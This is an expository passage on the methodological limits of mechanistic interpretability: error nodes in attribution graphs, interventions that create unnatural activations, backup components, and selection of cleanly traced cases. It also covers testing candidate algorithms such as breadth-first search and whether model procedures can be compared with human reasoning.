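An attribution graph can be wrong wherever the substitute model it is built from is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for each prompt that makes the substitute's output match the original model's, but the correction leaves part of the computation unexplained. In *circuit-tracer*, a software tool that builds such graphs, this part appears as "error nodes". If much of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes, the graph leaves out much of the computation.

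A small error doesn't guarantee that the substitute takes the same steps. For example, a substitute for the lamp network could compute "at least one, but not both" and give the right output for every setting. Researchers can check the graph against interventions in the original model. This works moderately well, though less well over many layers, and it tests only the connections they choose to check.

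### Interventions that create unnatural activations

Setting a neuron to zero to test what it does can give it a value it never has in normal use. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was choosing between two possible capitals for a country. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz then gave the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model needed whatever the country was, rather than stored facts about capitals.

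Values from other prompts are therefore a better check than random neurons, but still an imperfect one. Yavuz also tested questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar and the unstated link is Simba. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was Simba usually made the models begin their answer with "Simba". But across such questions, copying values from an unrelated question shifted the models away from the right answer about half as much, so part of the effect was general disruption.

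An intervention can also combine values that are each normal but never normally occur together. In the lamp network, A and B are never active together, so the four settings don't show whether the last step is "A or B" or "A or B, but not both". Forcing both to be active turns the lamp on, which favours the first, but only by putting the network in a state it never normally enters. Similarly, making features several times stronger than normal, as in the experiment with opposites and synonyms, shows what a direction can make the model do. That may be more than the direction normally does.

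Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about interventions that might activate "dormant pathways", which are connections that do nothing in normal use. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. This is a good defence if the goal is control, but a weak one if the goal is to find out which procedure the model normally follows.

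### Backup components

Removing a part can also make it look less important than it is, because another part may take over. In GPT-2, some attention heads supply the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that found backup heads, which do little until researchers remove the main ones. The same problem arises in studies of brain damage, since other areas may take over the damaged area's role.

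Removing components in combination can reveal roles that removing them one at a time misses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses logic gates to describe how components combine. If a result needs both of two components (AND), removing either one destroys it. If either is enough (OR), the result changes only when both are removed. If their contributions add up, removing either one has a partial effect.

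Checking every combination of neurons is possible only for small groups. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to make one model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while a second model needed at least seven and a third at least eight. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. A group of 40 neurons has about a trillion subsets, so for larger groups researchers have to choose which combinations to try and may miss another subset that can also change the answer.

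### Selecting cases that trace cleanly

Published traces tend to be successes, and many studies begin by excluding questions that the model gets wrong. Only 10 or 11 of Yavuz's 20 two-step questions qualified for each model. The method can also affect which cases are studied, since the Jacobian lens works less well when the name of a step takes several tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one token, which leaves out behaviour that develops over a longer text.

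Researchers can check how general an explanation is by applying it unchanged to new prompts. Yavuz's groups had almost the same effects when the same question was reworded, but typically only 5 to 12% as much effect on other two-step questions. This kind of test gives a success rate but doesn't show what the model does when the explanation fails. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* instead tests statistically whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, accounts for where it happens and has no unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model passed these tests, but circuits that others had discovered in trained models passed only to varying degrees.

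### Starting from a named algorithm

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field has concentrated on isolated mechanisms and should study algorithms systematically. They propose building a library of basic operations, such as copying or comparing, and of simple tasks that require them. Researchers would then study how models combine these operations, starting with candidate algorithms and looking for evidence that distinguishes them.

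In one study, researchers asked two Llama models whether a path led from the lobby to a particular room in a small building. Two classic methods for this are breadth-first search, which checks every room one door away, then every room two doors away, and so on, and depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying another. The researchers treated the pair of rooms with the most similar activations in each layer as a step of the search. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in the right order, and 24% matched depth-first search. In the smaller model, the position where the answer appears attended more to the correct route than to the wrong one in 14 of 32 layers and less in only three. This suggests that the model gradually focuses on the correct route without searching every route.

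The negative result depends on the assumption that each layer carries out one step and that similar activations reveal it. A model might search breadth-first in some other way. But because Eberle and colleagues fixed this assumption in advance, their test could give a negative result, unlike one that allows any matching. To support their positive suggestion, they would need interventions, since attention patterns alone don't show what determines the answer.

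### Several mechanisms at once

If a model runs several algorithms together, asking which one it uses may have no single answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is typical. They define understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
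| State of the world | Facts about things, including facts that change | The Othello model's record of the board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A small transformer's method of adding on a circle |

The small transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. At first it only memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get nearly all new sums right. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to place numbers on circles and add them by rotation. They tracked the shift from memorisation to this method by switching off either the circuit that carried it out or everything else at different stages of training. No one has identified an algorithm for addition in a large model nearly as completely.

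Beckmann and Queloz say that models usually combine good mechanisms with crude ones. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path that makes every sport more likely and another that connects Jordan with basketball. The Othello model has general representations of the board, but also neurons that track how late in the game it is and favour moves that are common at that stage. Near the end of a game, it seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simple rules are then good enough. For syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can override it.

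Here the model runs several computations, unlike in the lamp example, where two explanations describe a single computation. Researchers can sometimes separate these computations. When they suppressed one of the two paths Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, the last digit changed, but its estimate of the total mostly stayed the same. If several circuits pass such tests, the correct explanation may include all of them.

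Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture makes models unlike people. They accept that people also use shortcuts and parallel processes, but say people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people usually find such principles through long, deliberate work, whereas most of the model mechanisms they discuss operate within a single forward pass. People are also influenced by believable content when they judge syllogisms, so that example shows a similarity as much as a difference. Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a committee whose members mostly work in isolation, without central control. The J-space experiments suggest that the parts of a model share more information than this, at least for tasks with several steps.

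### What resemblance to human reasoning would require

The three levels provide a standard for judging whether a system understands a task, but not whether two systems use the same procedure. A person who divides by 113 and takes the remainder understands modular addition at least as well as the small transformer, but uses a different procedure. To show that a person and a model use the same procedure, researchers would have to specify the procedure and its level of detail, then show that both reach the same intermediate results in the same order and that changing one of these results leads both to the same wrong answer. These predictions should differ from those of a rival procedure.

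Researchers can test the role of written steps in both people and language models by changing an intermediate result. If an experimenter secretly changes one while someone is multiplying 36 by 24 on paper, the final answer should change by a predictable amount, as it does when researchers alter a chain of thought that a model depends on. Thinking aloud, verbal interference and brain damage give much less precise evidence about a person's silent steps, because none of them can replace one silent result with another.

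Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists divide the brain into regions mainly by anatomy, disagree about the divisions, and generally don't know how a region's output depends on its input. Most recordings in 2017 covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. They knew the state of every transistor in the chip at every moment, and the standard methods still fell well short of explaining the chip. A comparison between people and models therefore relies on an uncertain procedure for each, and the one for people is harder to test.

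A coarser description makes a match easier to establish but less informative. Ann and Ben both "put the cards in order", though they use different sorting methods. A person and a model may both work out Austin from Dallas by first identifying Texas, but so would a clerk using two lookup tables. To find out whether the person and the model recall that Dallas is in Texas in the same way, researchers would need a more detailed account of both. They have a partial graph for the model and nothing comparable for the person.
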